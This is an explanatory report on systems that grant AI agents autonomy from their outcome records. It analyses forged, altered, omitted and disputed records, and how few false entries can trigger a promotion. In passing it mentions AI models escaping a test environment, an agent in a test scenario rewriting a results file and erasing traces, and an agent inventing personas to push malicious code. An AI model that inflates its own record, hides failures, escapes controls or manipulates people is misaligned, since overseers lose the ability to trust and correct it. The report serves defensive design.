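# Forged, altered and disputed success records in systems that let AI agents earn autonomy

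## How past outcomes come to set an AI agent's permissions

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that acts in other computer systems, for example by looking up an order, sending an email or paying a refund. An organisation that uses an agent must decide which actions it may take without a person's prior approval. These actions make up the agent's *autonomy level*. Many organisations choose that level once, and crudely. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, an article from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes the usual options as full access, which is risky because agents fail unpredictably, and read-only access, which leaves most of the agent's value unused.

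Another approach bases an agent's level of autonomy on its record. The agent starts with little freedom, a person or a system records how each task turned out, and a long enough run of good results earns it more. Government advice favours this approach. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States), recommends increasing an agent's independence in steps and rolling it back after failures. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice in July, after AI models under test at OpenAI escaped their testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use.

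When an AI agent's past results determine its permissions, the record of those results becomes a security control. Anyone who can forge, edit or hide an entry can change what the agent is later allowed to do.

### The loop, one refund at a time

Take an online shop that uses an agent to handle refunds. The shop is invented and its numbers are illustrative. A manager must approve each refund until the agent's record shows more than 95% of its last 50 refunds as correct. From then on the agent may pay refunds alone, unless the share drops back to 95% or below. Each refund goes round the same loop:

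1. **The agent acts.** It reads a customer's return request, proposes a refund of £40, and pays it once the manager approves.
2. **A source observes the result.** A *source* is the person, program or device that reports an outcome. Here it is the returns desk, which opens the parcel some days later and finds the right goods or, say, an empty box. (This is how a refund that the manager approved can still turn out wrong.)
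3. **The system stores an *outcome record*,** an entry stating that a named agent took a named action and how it turned out, according to a named source.
4. **An *autonomy rule* computes a score.** The autonomy rule is the published calculation that leads from outcome records to an autonomy level. The shop's rule counts the correct refunds among the last 50. Those 50 are its *rolling window*: each new record pushes the oldest one out.
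5. **The score selects the level.** Above 95% the agent may pay without asking. At 95% or below it may not.
6. **A gateway enforces the level.** The gateway is a program that stands between the agent and the payment system. It looks up the agent's current level at every request and either lets the payment through or holds it for the manager.

The next refund then starts under a permission that earlier refunds produced.

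The shop's agent now has 45 correct refunds out of 50, or 90%. It needs 48 to reach 95%, since 95% of 50 is 47.5. How soon it gets there depends on where its five errors are in the window. If they are the five oldest entries, three more correct refunds will push three errors out and bring it to 48. If they are the five newest, it needs 48 correct refunds in a row.

A *promotion* raises the agent's autonomy level, and a *demotion* lowers it. *Recalibration* means running the rule again on new or corrected records. Some promotions are easy to miss because the level's name stays the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes tying an agent's permissions to current evidence, applies its promotion test to any change that allows at least one consequential request the earlier permissions would have stopped. By that test, raising the refund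 limit from £50 to £100 is a promotion, even if the shop calls it a settings change.

The last step of the loop works only if the agent cannot influence it. AWS runs some quick safety checks inside the agent's process but places the gateway outside it, so that enforcement does not depend on how the agent behaves. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would bar agents from modifying their own privileges and keep them in enclaves from which they cannot write to the logs. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a company-wide store of text files that people and agents read and edit together, but language-model agents cannot change the fields that hold an agent's trust level.

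### What an outcome record has to hold

A rule can only be as exact as the entries it uses. Six fields per entry are enough to run the shop's rule and let someone check it afterwards.

| Field | Example entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent, build 7 | Nobody knows whose level the result should move |
| Action | Paid £40 on order 1182 | Nobody can look up what the result refers to |
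| Result | Incorrect: parcel empty | The rule has nothing to count |
| Source | Returns desk | Nobody knows whom to ask, or whether to believe it |
| Time | Paid 14 May, reported 19 May | The rule cannot pick out the last 50 refunds |
| Rule version | Refund rule, version 3 | Nobody can tell which calculation used the entry |

The agent field in a success record needs to identify more than the model. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) defines the holder of a permission as the model plus everything around it, including its instructions, memory, tools and planning loop. Under that definition, if the shop keeps the model but rewrites the instructions, "refund agent" refers to a new agent, and the old results describe the previous one. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts financial agents into tiers and assigns a tier to each deployment.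 Two shops that run the same agent would therefore keep separate records for it.

Each refund has two dates, the date of payment and the date its outcome is reported. If the shop orders its window by payment date, a report that arrives five days late changes a score on which the gateway has already acted. If it orders by report date, late reports don't change earlier scores, but the window no longer holds the agent's 50 latest refunds. Either order works if the rule states which one it uses.

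The rule version matters because rules are easy to change. In AWS's design, the scoring model and tier thresholds are set in configuration, so an operator can change them without rebuilding anything. If the entries don't record the version, a jump in the score could mean that the agent improved or that someone moved a threshold.

AWS's own audit record covers the agent's reasoning, the tool and input it chose, the policy that applied, the success or failure, and the effect on trust. AWS calls this sequence Think, Plan, Act, Observe, Score. It includes much more than the shop stores about why the agent acted. Unlike the table, though, AWS's list has no entry for who or what judged the action a success, or for the version of the scoring rule.

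Two standard tools from cryptography help protect entries like these. The first, a *hash function*, turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and always gives the same string for the same data. Changing one digit of the refund amount changes the string. Nobody has a practical way to find two inputs that share a string, so a short hash kept in a safe place can reveal a change to a long record.

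A *digital signature* is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given piece of data, and anyone with the matching public key can check. If the returns desk signs its report, anyone with the public key can confirm that the report was signed with the desk's key and has not changed since. They cannot confirm from the signature that the parcel held what the desk wrote.

### Autonomy, capability and access

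*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Someone therefore chooses an agent's level of autonomy, and it doesn't follow automatically from the agent's ability. An agent that must consult its user before every step has low autonomy, however capable it is. A program that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. The paper's five levels accordingly describe the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Promoting the agent in the shop would change the manager's role from approver to something close to observer, without making the agent any better at refunds.

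Ordinary access rights determine whether the agent's credentials give it access to the payment system. The refund agent has that access from its first day, and its autonomy level determines whether it must ask before using it. Zhang and Zhang draw a similar distinction with three terms: *competence* is what the agent can work out, *affordance* is what actions its software makes possible, and *authority* is what effects the surrounding system will permit. Only authority is a permission. In practice, the published designs let a promotion change both access and approval requirements. At AWS's lowest tier, for instance, the agent cannot write anything, even with a manager's consent.

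Most designs also keep some permissions independent of past outcomes. Zhang and Zhang want the user to set a ceiling on the agent's permissions in advance. Good results can then expand those permissions up to the ceiling but cannot raise it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would let agents with a reputation score above a threshold hold standing permission for routine tasks whose effects are easy to reverse. In fields such as healthcare, it would have permissions adapt to the risk of the task. A shop might follow both by letting the agent's record determine whether it can issue refunds up to £100 and always sending larger ones to the manager.

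### Three published promotion rules

In AWS's graduated autonomy, a scoring engine gives each agent a score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. Every new agent starts in the lowest tier, however well it did in tests. To enter a higher tier, an agent must score five points above the bottom of that tier's range, but it drops out only when its score falls to the bottom of that range.

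| Tier | Range | Score to enter | Score at which it drops out | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 Probation | 0–40 | – | – | Read and list only |
| T2 Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | 41 | Write as well; a person approves high-risk actions |
| T3 Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | 71 | Execute and modify; people review anomalies |
| T4 Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | 91 | Full access; audit afterwards only |

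The five-point gap keeps an agent from switching back and forth between tiers. The shop's rule has no such gap, so an agent promoted at 48 of 50 can be demoted after its next error. Another reason promotion at AWS is slow is that the score must stay above the entry line for the entire window, which seems to mean 50 actions in a row. Demotion is immediate when the safety measure falls below its own floor, or when the system detects an injection, which is text planted to hijack the agent's instructions.

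The separate floor for safety matters because an agent with perfect marks on the other four measures and zero for safety would still average 80, well inside the Trusted range. AWS gives no value for the floor, so each adopter has to choose one. Operators' rejections also limit the safety measure. If they reject 30% of an agent's proposed actions, the measure cannot exceed 70.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) presents an open specification that names its levels of autonomy after job ranks. An Intern only observes and reports. A Junior makes recommendations, and a person must approve every action. A Senior acts and notifies people afterwards, while a Principal runs its own domain under strategic oversight. An agent must pass all five gates to move up a level.

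| Gate | To Junior | To Senior | To Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: time at previous level | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Performance: accuracy | None set | Above 95% | Above 99% |
| Performance: availability | Above 99% | Above 99.5% | Above 99.9% |
| Security validation | Vulnerability assessment, configuration audit | Adds penetration testing | Adds adversarial testing |
| Business value | Success metrics, baseline, stakeholder sign-off | Adds return on investment | As for Senior |
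| Incident record | No critical incidents | Adds root-cause analysis and verified fixes | As for Senior |
| Governance sign-off | Technical and business owners | Adds security team | Adds risk committee |

The accuracy figure for leaving the Junior level is the share of the agent's recommendations that people accepted, which must exceed 95% over at least four weeks. A Senior agent acts without asking first, so there are no acceptances to count, and the Alliance's article does not specify who judges whether 99% of its actions were accurate. The article sets a minimum number of weeks but no minimum number of actions, so a Junior agent that made five recommendations in a month, all accepted, would meet the accuracy test as written.

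**The Digital Apprentice.** Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give each *skill* of an agent its own level, so an agent could draft letters alone and still need approval for refunds. There are four states. The agent first only observes, then drafts in a sandbox where a person reviews everything, then produces work that a person endorses before it takes effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring. The central quantity is the correction rate over a window *W* of consecutive outputs:

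$$\rho(W) = \frac{\text{outputs in } W \text{ that a person had to correct}}{\text{all outputs in } W}$$

Moving from observation to the sandbox takes only a person's authorisation. Each later promotion requires all of the following:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The correction rate is at or below a fixed limit.
- If the organisation has a validated program for scoring quality, a set proportion of the window's outputs clears a set mark.
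- A person has authorised the promotion, and the system has recorded it.

Suppose each window holds 20 outputs, and a person corrects 6 in the first, 4 in the second, 3 in the third and 1 in the fourth. The correction rate has fallen three times in a row, from 30% to 5%. If the limit is 5%, the skill qualifies and a person may promote it. The system automatically demotes the skill by rolling it back when the correction rate passes a separate limit or when the inputs look too different from earlier ones.

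Weber and Taneja leave nearly all of these limits unspecified. The only number they fix in the promotion rule is the three-window gap. Their first condition requires the correction rate to be strictly lower than it was three windows earlier, so a skill that needed no corrections then cannot meet it. This means a flawless agent could never be promoted, while one that began badly and improved would meet the condition.

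The three rules can give different results for the same agent. The refund agent got 45 of 50 refunds right, so its 90% accuracy is below the 95% that the Agentic Trust Framework requires. In AWS's scheme, accuracy is a quarter of the score, so an agent with 90 for accuracy and full marks elsewhere would score 97.5, enough for the Autonomous tier. If each wrong refund counts as one correction, the agent's correction rate under the Digital Apprentice is 10%, and whether that is low enough depends on a limit that the organisation has yet to choose.

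All three also use people's reactions as evidence, whether acceptances, corrections or rejections. Weber and Taneja concede that a low correction rate may occur because the reviewer has stopped checking the agent's work. The Agentic Trust Framework and the Digital Apprentice require a person to approve promotions, while AWS describes no such step.

### How much of this is in use

Most of these systems are proposals. AWS offers its weights and tiers as a starting template and reports no results from a live system. The Cloud Security Alliance describes one case, in which an unnamed healthcare IT team adopted the framework after a near miss with an automation that had too many privileges. The team's agent spent two weeks as an Intern and then became a Junior, and people approved more than 95% of its recommendations without changes. The account ends before the agent acted alone. Weber and Taneja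 ran a small pilot with 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, but they had another AI model judge the quality of the agent's writing, and they promoted no agents.

*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) tests a scoring rule in simulation. The rule adds 0.5 times an agent's trust value to 0.3 times its stability, subtracts 0.2 times its risk, and maps the result to one of six levels. The simulator attaches no actual permissions to these levels. Progressive Trust, a draft at the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, would turn an agent's history into recommendations for a person to accept or refuse.

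Current practice looks simpler. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a survey with 418 responses from IT and security professionals. Of these, 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and review the riskier ones, 24% keep a person involved in most tasks, and 13% run agents fully autonomously. The main signals used to govern agents' behaviour were the risk of the action (63%) and human authorisation (53%). Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Even so, the answers suggest that most organisations set permissions by the kind of task and not by the agent's score.

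Individual users trust an agent more as they gain experience with it, based on what they remember of earlier sessions rather than a computed score. Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports from the same study that the share had passed 40% by 750 sessions.

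Organisations seem to plan least for demoting agents. An executive at the invoicing software company Basware writes in TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy* that almost every deployment plan describes how an agent's authority expands, but very few describe how it is reduced.

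## The ways a record can be wrong, and how many wrong records it takes

The refund agent has 45 correct refunds in its window of 50 and needs 48 before it may pay refunds on its own. It could reach 48 through better work or through a wrong record. A record can go wrong in four ways, which affect the loop at different points.

A *forged record* is one that did not come from the source it names, or that describes an action that never happened. It enters between the observation and the store. For example, an entry says the returns desk found the right goods in order 1190, but the desk reported nothing about that order. *Tampering* means changing or deleting a record, or the score computed from it, after it was made. For example, the desk reports an empty parcel and the system stores the report, but someone later changes "incorrect" to "correct". An *omission* is an outcome that nobody recorded,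 so it never reaches the store. *Repudiation* is a party's denial, true or false, that it took an action or made a report. It happens after the record is made and doesn't change any entry. If the agent's vendor denies that its agent paid order 1182, the shop must decide whether that failure still counts the next time it runs the autonomy rule.

Deleted and omitted failures are both missing from the window, but a backup or an old hash may still reveal a deleted one because it was once recorded. An omitted failure never entered the store, so it left nothing there to compare against.

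Forgery, tampering and repudiation correspond to three of the six threats in STRIDE, a checklist that Kohnfelder and Garg wrote for an internal Microsoft journal in *The threats to our products* (1999). STRIDE calls forgery *spoofing*, which means impersonating a valid user or resource. It has no separate category for omission. Kohnfelder and Garg put ways of avoiding the log under repudiation, because a person can easily deny an action that left no trace. For an autonomy rule, omission deserves its own name because an unrecorded failure raises the agent's score even if nobody denies anything.

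Other sources make some of these distinctions differently. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, distinguishes inserting false data from replacing valid data with it, which is close to the difference between forging and editing. The glossary's earlier edition, as summarized on the website of UMBC, an American university, counts only false denials as repudiation. That definition is too narrow for the shop, which cannot know when a denial arrives whether it is false. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) applies STRIDE to AI agents and uses "tampering" to mean running an altered model in an agent's place, which would not change the shop's entries.

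### Who or what could cause it

- An outsider with no account in the shop's systems can most easily forge, by sending reports in the desk's name. Editing or suppressing a report means breaking in first. Where anyone may report, one person can run many accounts that look independent. These are *Sybil identities*, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found them inflating the scores of AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain.
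- A rival gains when the agent looks bad. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls unfair negative assessments of competitors *bad-mouthing*, and lists it beside collusion, in which a group raises its members' scores.
- The agent's vendor gains when its product looks reliable. If it also runs the software that writes the records, it can cause all four problems. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, examine a similar motive among companies whose language models compete in public rankings, where a high place brings publicity, funding and revenue.
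- An insider may have direct access to the store. A database administrator can edit entries, a clerk can neglect to file them, and either can later deny having done so. Kohnfelder and Garg conceded that Microsoft could do very little to protect a system from a rogue administrator.
- The agent itself can tamper if it can write to the store. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) includes a test scenario, not an observed incident, in which an agent rewrites a results file to make an AI model look more accurate and then erases the traces.
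- A software fault needs no motive. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, a design for a gateway that checks each of an agent's tool calls, point out that one missing logging call can leave a decision unrecorded.

### Faults and attacks that leave the same record

Every one of the four problems can arise by accident. The examples below are invented for the shop.

| Kind | Attack | Fault | What the shop sees |
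|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Someone resends an old success report | The desk's software resends it after a timeout | Two successes for one refund |
| Tampering | An administrator edits a result code | A database upgrade turns an unfamiliar code into "correct" | A success where a failure stood |
| Omission | A clerk withholds reports of empty parcels | The desk's form crashes when the clerk attaches a photo | No entry |
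| Repudiation | The vendor falsely denies a payment | Two agents share a login, and the vendor truthfully denies a payment logged under it | A failure in dispute |

The resent report is the hardest to classify. The desk did write it, so the duplicate carries the desk's valid signature whether a thief or a retry sent it. It still counts as forged because it describes a second refund that never happened. Kohnfelder and Garg list the replayed message under spoofing and blame a missing check on the order of messages. Without that check, an accidental duplicate also gets through.

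The loss of only failures from a record isn't reliable evidence of an attack, because a fault can have the same effect. If the desk's form requires a photo only for a wrong or empty parcel, a crash in the photo upload removes only failures.

One real system overrated its agents without any attack. In *Earned Autonomy*, Schachter, a game developer, describes how he scored his own AI agents. His first version counted every approved draft as a full success, but users often rewrote drafts before approving them, so agents reached the top level, Auto-Execute, on work that people were fixing. The later version measures how much of the text the user changed. An untouched draft adds one point to the success count, a draft with 41–70% changed adds nothing, and one with more than 70% changed adds half a point to the failure count. Nobody had forged, altered, omitted or disowned any record in the first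 version, but the authentic approvals still overstated how well the agents had done.

Security definitions of threats include accidents. Kohnfelder and Garg define a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can harm a system, and their examples of tampering include data corrupted by faulty code. Shirey divides threats into intentional and accidental ones. The shop can likewise correct the agent's score as soon as it finds a wrong entry, and decide later whether to repair a program or investigate a person.

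### Three edits or fifty-one additions

The number of false entries needed depends heavily on what the person behind them can do. Suppose first that the shop holds 50 records and its rule counts all of them. Let *n* be the number of records, *f* the number of failures and *q* the share of successes the agent must exceed, here 0.95.

| Change to the record | How many it takes | For 45 of 50 | Result |
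|---|---|---|---|
| Edit failures into successes | More than $f-(1-q)n$ | 3 | 48 of 50, 96% |
| Delete failures | More than $\dfrac{f-(1-q)n}{q}$ | 3 | 45 of 47, 95.7% |
| Add successes | More than $\dfrac{f}{1-q}-n$ | 51 | 96 of 101, 95.05% |

Raising an agent's success rate by adding successes takes many records because the failures stay. Under a 95% rule, fifty records allow 2.5 failures, and each added success raises that limit by only 0.05. An agent with five failures would still fall short after fifty additions, because it would be at exactly 95% and the rule requires more than that.

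A rolling window reduces the number of successes an attacker must add. If the failures sit at every tenth place, counting from the oldest entry, then 30 added successes push out three of them and leave 48 successes in the window of 50. No arrangement of the failures requires more than 48 additions. An attacker who deletes failures instead may have to delete slightly more of them, because older entries move into the window to replace the deleted ones. In the same example, the first older entry to move in is also a failure, so the attacker must delete four failures instead of three.

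The difference grows with the length of the record. An agent with 450 correct refunds out of 500 needs 26 edits or 501 additions under a rule that counts every refund. Under the rolling window, it still needs at most 48 additions.

The window makes a false promotion harder to keep. An agent that is right 90% of the time produces about five failures in every 50 refunds, and the shop's rule allows two. Someone therefore has to keep editing or hiding about three failures in every 50 refunds to preserve the agent's autonomy. In a design like AWS's, the score must stay above the line for an entire window before promotion, so some of that tampering has to happen beforehand.

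A few records can be enough to change a public ranking of language models. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the model in first place, and found that two out of 57,477 were enough. Both votes recorded losses by the second-place model to models ranked 43rd or lower. The second-place model had taken part in more comparisons than any other, so a long record did not prevent two votes from changing its rank.

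The number of wrong records needed to change a result depends on how close the scores are to the threshold. The top two models on Chatbot Arena had nearly equal scores, so removing two particular votes was enough to change the leader. On MT-bench, where expert annotators judge answers to 80 carefully designed questions, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 judgments to do the same. They attribute the difference to better questions and better judges. Their analysis doesn't assume bad intent, so a fault that lost those two votes would change the leader just as an attacker could.

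Fleisig and colleagues found that moving a model up two or three places took about 2,000 added votes in a set of 100,000. The two results aren't directly comparable, because one concerns a near tie at the top and the other models throughout the ranking. Still, they fit the pattern in the shop, where someone who can choose which existing records to remove needs to remove far fewer than someone who can only add records would need to add.

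### Promotion by luck

An agent can also cross the line with a perfectly accurate record. Suppose each refund has an independent 90% chance of being correct. The probability of at most two failures in 50 is

$$0.9^{50} + 50(0.1)(0.9^{49}) + 1225(0.1^2)(0.9^{48}) \approx 0.112$$

so the agent reaches 48 of 50 by luck about 11% of the time. That is for a single window. Over six separate windows, or 300 refunds, the chance that at least one qualifies is about 51%. The shop checks after every refund, which includes those six windows and many more between them, so its agent has a better than even chance of an undeserved promotion somewhere along the way. Weber and Taneja reduce this problem by testing for promotion only on windows that do not overlap, and they leave rolling windows for monitoring.

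A stricter rule would require enough evidence to rule out luck. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would get 59 refunds right in a row with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.049, and an agent with a lower rate would do so even less often. A run of 59 successes is therefore the shortest that shows a rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. Allowing one failure raises the requirement to 93 refunds, and allowing two raises it to 124, compared with the 50 refunds in which the shop allows two failures.

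Schachter's thresholds are looser still. Auto-Execute requires a trust score of at least 0.85 and an uncertainty of at most 0.15, and uncertainty falls as evidence accumulates. A new agent meets both thresholds after twelve straight approvals, although a separate check on the stakes can still hold back a particular action. An agent that is right 90% of the time has about a 28% chance of getting its first twelve actions right, but forging twelve approvals would let it meet the thresholds every time.

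Requiring 59 clean results protects much better against luck than against a dishonest record-keeper. It lowers the 90% agent's chance of passing on its next 59 refunds to 0.2%, from about 11% under the shop's rule. But the agent will average between six and seven failures on the way to 59 successes, so someone who can hide failures has to hide about seven, up from three.

### Scores that weigh failures more heavily

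Many designs replace the plain percentage with a score based on the *Beta distribution*, a curve that describes what an unknown success rate is likely to be, given a count of successes *a* and a count of failures *b*. Its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, use this average as a trust score, with two changes. Old evidence fades, and a failure counts for more than a success. After each result they update the counts as follows, where *s* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

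$$a \leftarrow \gamma a + s, \qquad b \leftarrow \gamma b + w(1-s), \qquad T = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The forgetting factor γ is at most 1. At 0.985, the value used in simulation, a result loses half its weight after about 46 further results. The penalty *w* is the weight of one failure. The system keeps five such scores for each agent, covering different aspects of trust, and combines them before granting a permission.

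If the recorded success rate stays at *r*, each step adds *r* to *a* on average and *w*(1 − *r*) to *b*, while forgetting removes a fraction 1 − γ of each. The two effects balance when *a* = *r*/(1 − γ) and *b* = *w*(1 − *r*)/(1 − γ). The factor 1 − γ then cancels, and the score settles at

$$T^* = \frac{r}{r + w(1-r)}$$

Forgetting therefore affects how quickly the score settles, but not the value it settles at. With *r* = 0.9 and *w* = 3, the score is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. Nipu and colleagues found that simulated scores matched the formula to within 0.007 on average.

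The penalty lowers the score only for failures that are recorded. If 90 of 100 refunds are correct and seven of the ten failures are hidden, the recorded success rate rises from 90% to 90/93, or 96.8%, and the score rises from 0.75 to 90/(90 + 3 × 3), about 0.91. In general, hiding a share *h* of the failures has the same effect on the score as cutting the penalty from *w* to *w*(1 − *h*). With a penalty of three, hiding two thirds of the failures makes the score equal the true success rate, as if there were no extra penalty for failure.

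A heavier penalty for failures also means that hiding one raises the score more. Without it, hiding those seven failures would raise the score by 0.07, from 0.90 to 0.97. With *w* = 3, hiding them raises it by 0.16. In Schachter's system a rejection counts double, so an agent with 90% approvals settles at about 0.82, below the 0.85 required for Auto-Execute. If three of every ten rejections are missing from the record, the agent's score settles at 0.87.

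Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use a different formula with an even stronger imbalance. An agent starts at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the remaining distance to 1, and each anomaly, such as a request that the gateway refuses, cuts the score by 30%. One anomaly takes a new agent from 0.8 to 0.56, and it needs 79 normal outcomes to get back. Their sample policy for a bank requires 0.8 before an agent may send money, so hiding that one anomaly restores the permission just as forging 79 normal outcomes would. A rival who forged a single anomaly could likewise force an honest agent to produce 79 normal outcomes to recover its score.

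## Forged records and the authentication of sources

An outsider who cannot break into the shop's record store can still send it reports. The refund agent never needs more than 48 added successes to reach its threshold, so getting 48 false ones into the window is enough to promote it. A record is forged if its source is false or the action it describes never happened, whether or not its result is right. If the returns desk opens a real parcel, misjudges it and writes "correct", the record is wrong but not forged, and checking the sender will not catch the error.

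### Four ways to forge a success

An *impostor* sends a report in another source's name, which works if the store doesn't check who is writing. A password that never changes is a weak check, since anyone who learns it can keep using it. *Agent hijacking & lateral movement*, from Silverfort, which sells identity security, describes a flaw of this kind in the AI platform of ServiceNow, a workplace software company. Security researchers disclosed in December 2025 that a fixed credential and a loose link between credential and user let agents on the platform act under forged identities.

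A *replay* is a genuine report that somebody sends again with the desk's valid signature still on it. An eavesdropper can copy and resend a report without having the desk's key or understanding the message.

A report can also describe an action that never happened. ClawHub, a public registry of add-on skills for the AI agent OpenClaw, had this problem with its download counts. Users tend to trust skills with high counts, and a higher count also raised a skill in the search results. The normal download route limited how many requests one user or internet address could make, and it counted repeat downloads of a skill within an hour only once. But Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports that the developers had mistakenly exposed the function that raises the count, so anyone could call it without logging in and bypass both limits.

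Silverfort's researchers published a skill and sent the function more than 20,000 requests. Within minutes the skill was at the top of its category. Over six days it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, and each run sent the user's name and network domain to Silverfort's server. When the researchers asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendars, it picked theirs and gave the high score as its reason. Silverfort reported the flaw in March 2026, and ClawHub's team fixed it in under 24 hours.

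A party can use Sybil identities to send many reports that each seem to come from a different person. Suppose the shop let customers confirm that their refunds were right, and the agent's vendor opened 48 customer accounts. Every report would come from the account it names, but the records would still be forged because each presents its account as belonging to a separate customer who doesn't exist. In July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, an agent the institute was testing invented several people online and used them to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

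### Feedback on AI agents on three blockchains

The fullest evidence on false feedback about AI agents comes from ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers keep jointly. One of its registries lists agents and another collects feedback on them, so a person or program can look up an unfamiliar agent before hiring it. ERC-8004 sets no autonomy levels, but an organisation could easily use its scores in an autonomy rule. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* collected every entry on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May, a total of 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records.

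The researchers looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing where the money in their blockchain accounts, or *wallets*, first came from. A new wallet starts empty, and normally somebody has to send it a little currency before it can pay the fee for its first entry. The researchers looked up the first funder of every reviewer's wallet, then that funder's first funder, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose money led back to the same wallet, even when the reviewers were on different blockchains, and flagged the members as probable Sybil identities.

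| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged entries go | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one feedback record | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

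On BNB Smart Chain, 59.2% of reviewers is only 45 wallets, and they wrote nearly all the feedback.

Wallets that share a funder may still have different owners, since two strangers might buy their first coins from the same exchange and receive them from the same wallet. The study therefore calls its groups candidate campaigns. The method also misses anyone who funds each wallet separately. Still, some of the behaviour is hard to explain innocently. One operator on Base funded 80 wallets, each of which gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them never made another transaction. At Base's median price, those 800 records would have cost about $2.16.

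Among agents that also had unflagged feedback, the flagged feedback raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. One group of 20 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain wrote 21,863 records, nearly three quarters of which gave a score of 70. That looks more like automated submission than a campaign to praise particular agents. An autonomy rule based on these scores would be wrong whether the flagged feedback raised or lowered them.

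ERC-8004 bars owners from rating their own agents. Its contract, the program on the blockchain that accepts feedback, rejects reviews sent from the addresses of the agent's owner and authorised operators. But one person can have any number of addresses, so an owner can open a new wallet, send it a few cents and leave a perfect score from there.

Reviewers do not have to show that they dealt with the agent either. On each blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of records included neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the type used by x402, a system for automatic payments between programs. Some of the others may have used a free service or paid in another way, but nothing in the registry distinguishes them from people who never used the agent.

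Few ratings are enough to change a score, because most agents have so few. The average is 2.0 per rated agent on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and no rating can exceed *v*, then the number of top ratings that will lift the mean to a target τ is

$$k = \left\lceil n\,\frac{\tau - m}{v - \tau} \right\rceil$$

An agent with four ratings averaging 85 out of 100 needs two perfect scores to reach 90. Among ratings that appear to use a 0–100 scale, the median agent on each blockchain needs only one perfect score. The deployed contract is even easier to manipulate, because it accepts positive or negative numbers up to 10³⁸ in size and takes a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

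The permanent public blockchain that held the feedback prevented anyone from quietly changing an entry after submission. These entries came from the wallets they named, but they were false from the start. Reviewers can revoke their own feedback, which marks the entry without deleting it, but people who post false ratings have little reason to do so. The blockchain also preserved a record of the payments that had funded the wallets, without which the researchers could not have traced the groups.

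### Checking a report before it counts

The shop can authenticate reports more easily than an open registry can because it knows who should be reporting. It can run a series of checks on each report before counting it under the autonomy rule.

The shop first enrols the sources that may report outcomes, giving each one a secret key and listing what it may report on. The returns desk, for example, can report on refunds but not on stock orders. The record store rejects messages from anyone else, including accounts that strangers invent. Two returns desks should not share a key, because the shop could not then revoke one desk's access without cutting off the other. The check also has to cover every route into the record store. ClawHub had sensible limits on its normal download route but none on the function that its developers had left open.

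Many of the tools that agents use have no such checks. In April 2026, *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, surveyed more than 1,900 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these, 99.4% had no cryptographic check of identity, no signed messages and no protection against replay. An organisation that takes outcome reports from such a server has no cryptographic proof of who sent them.

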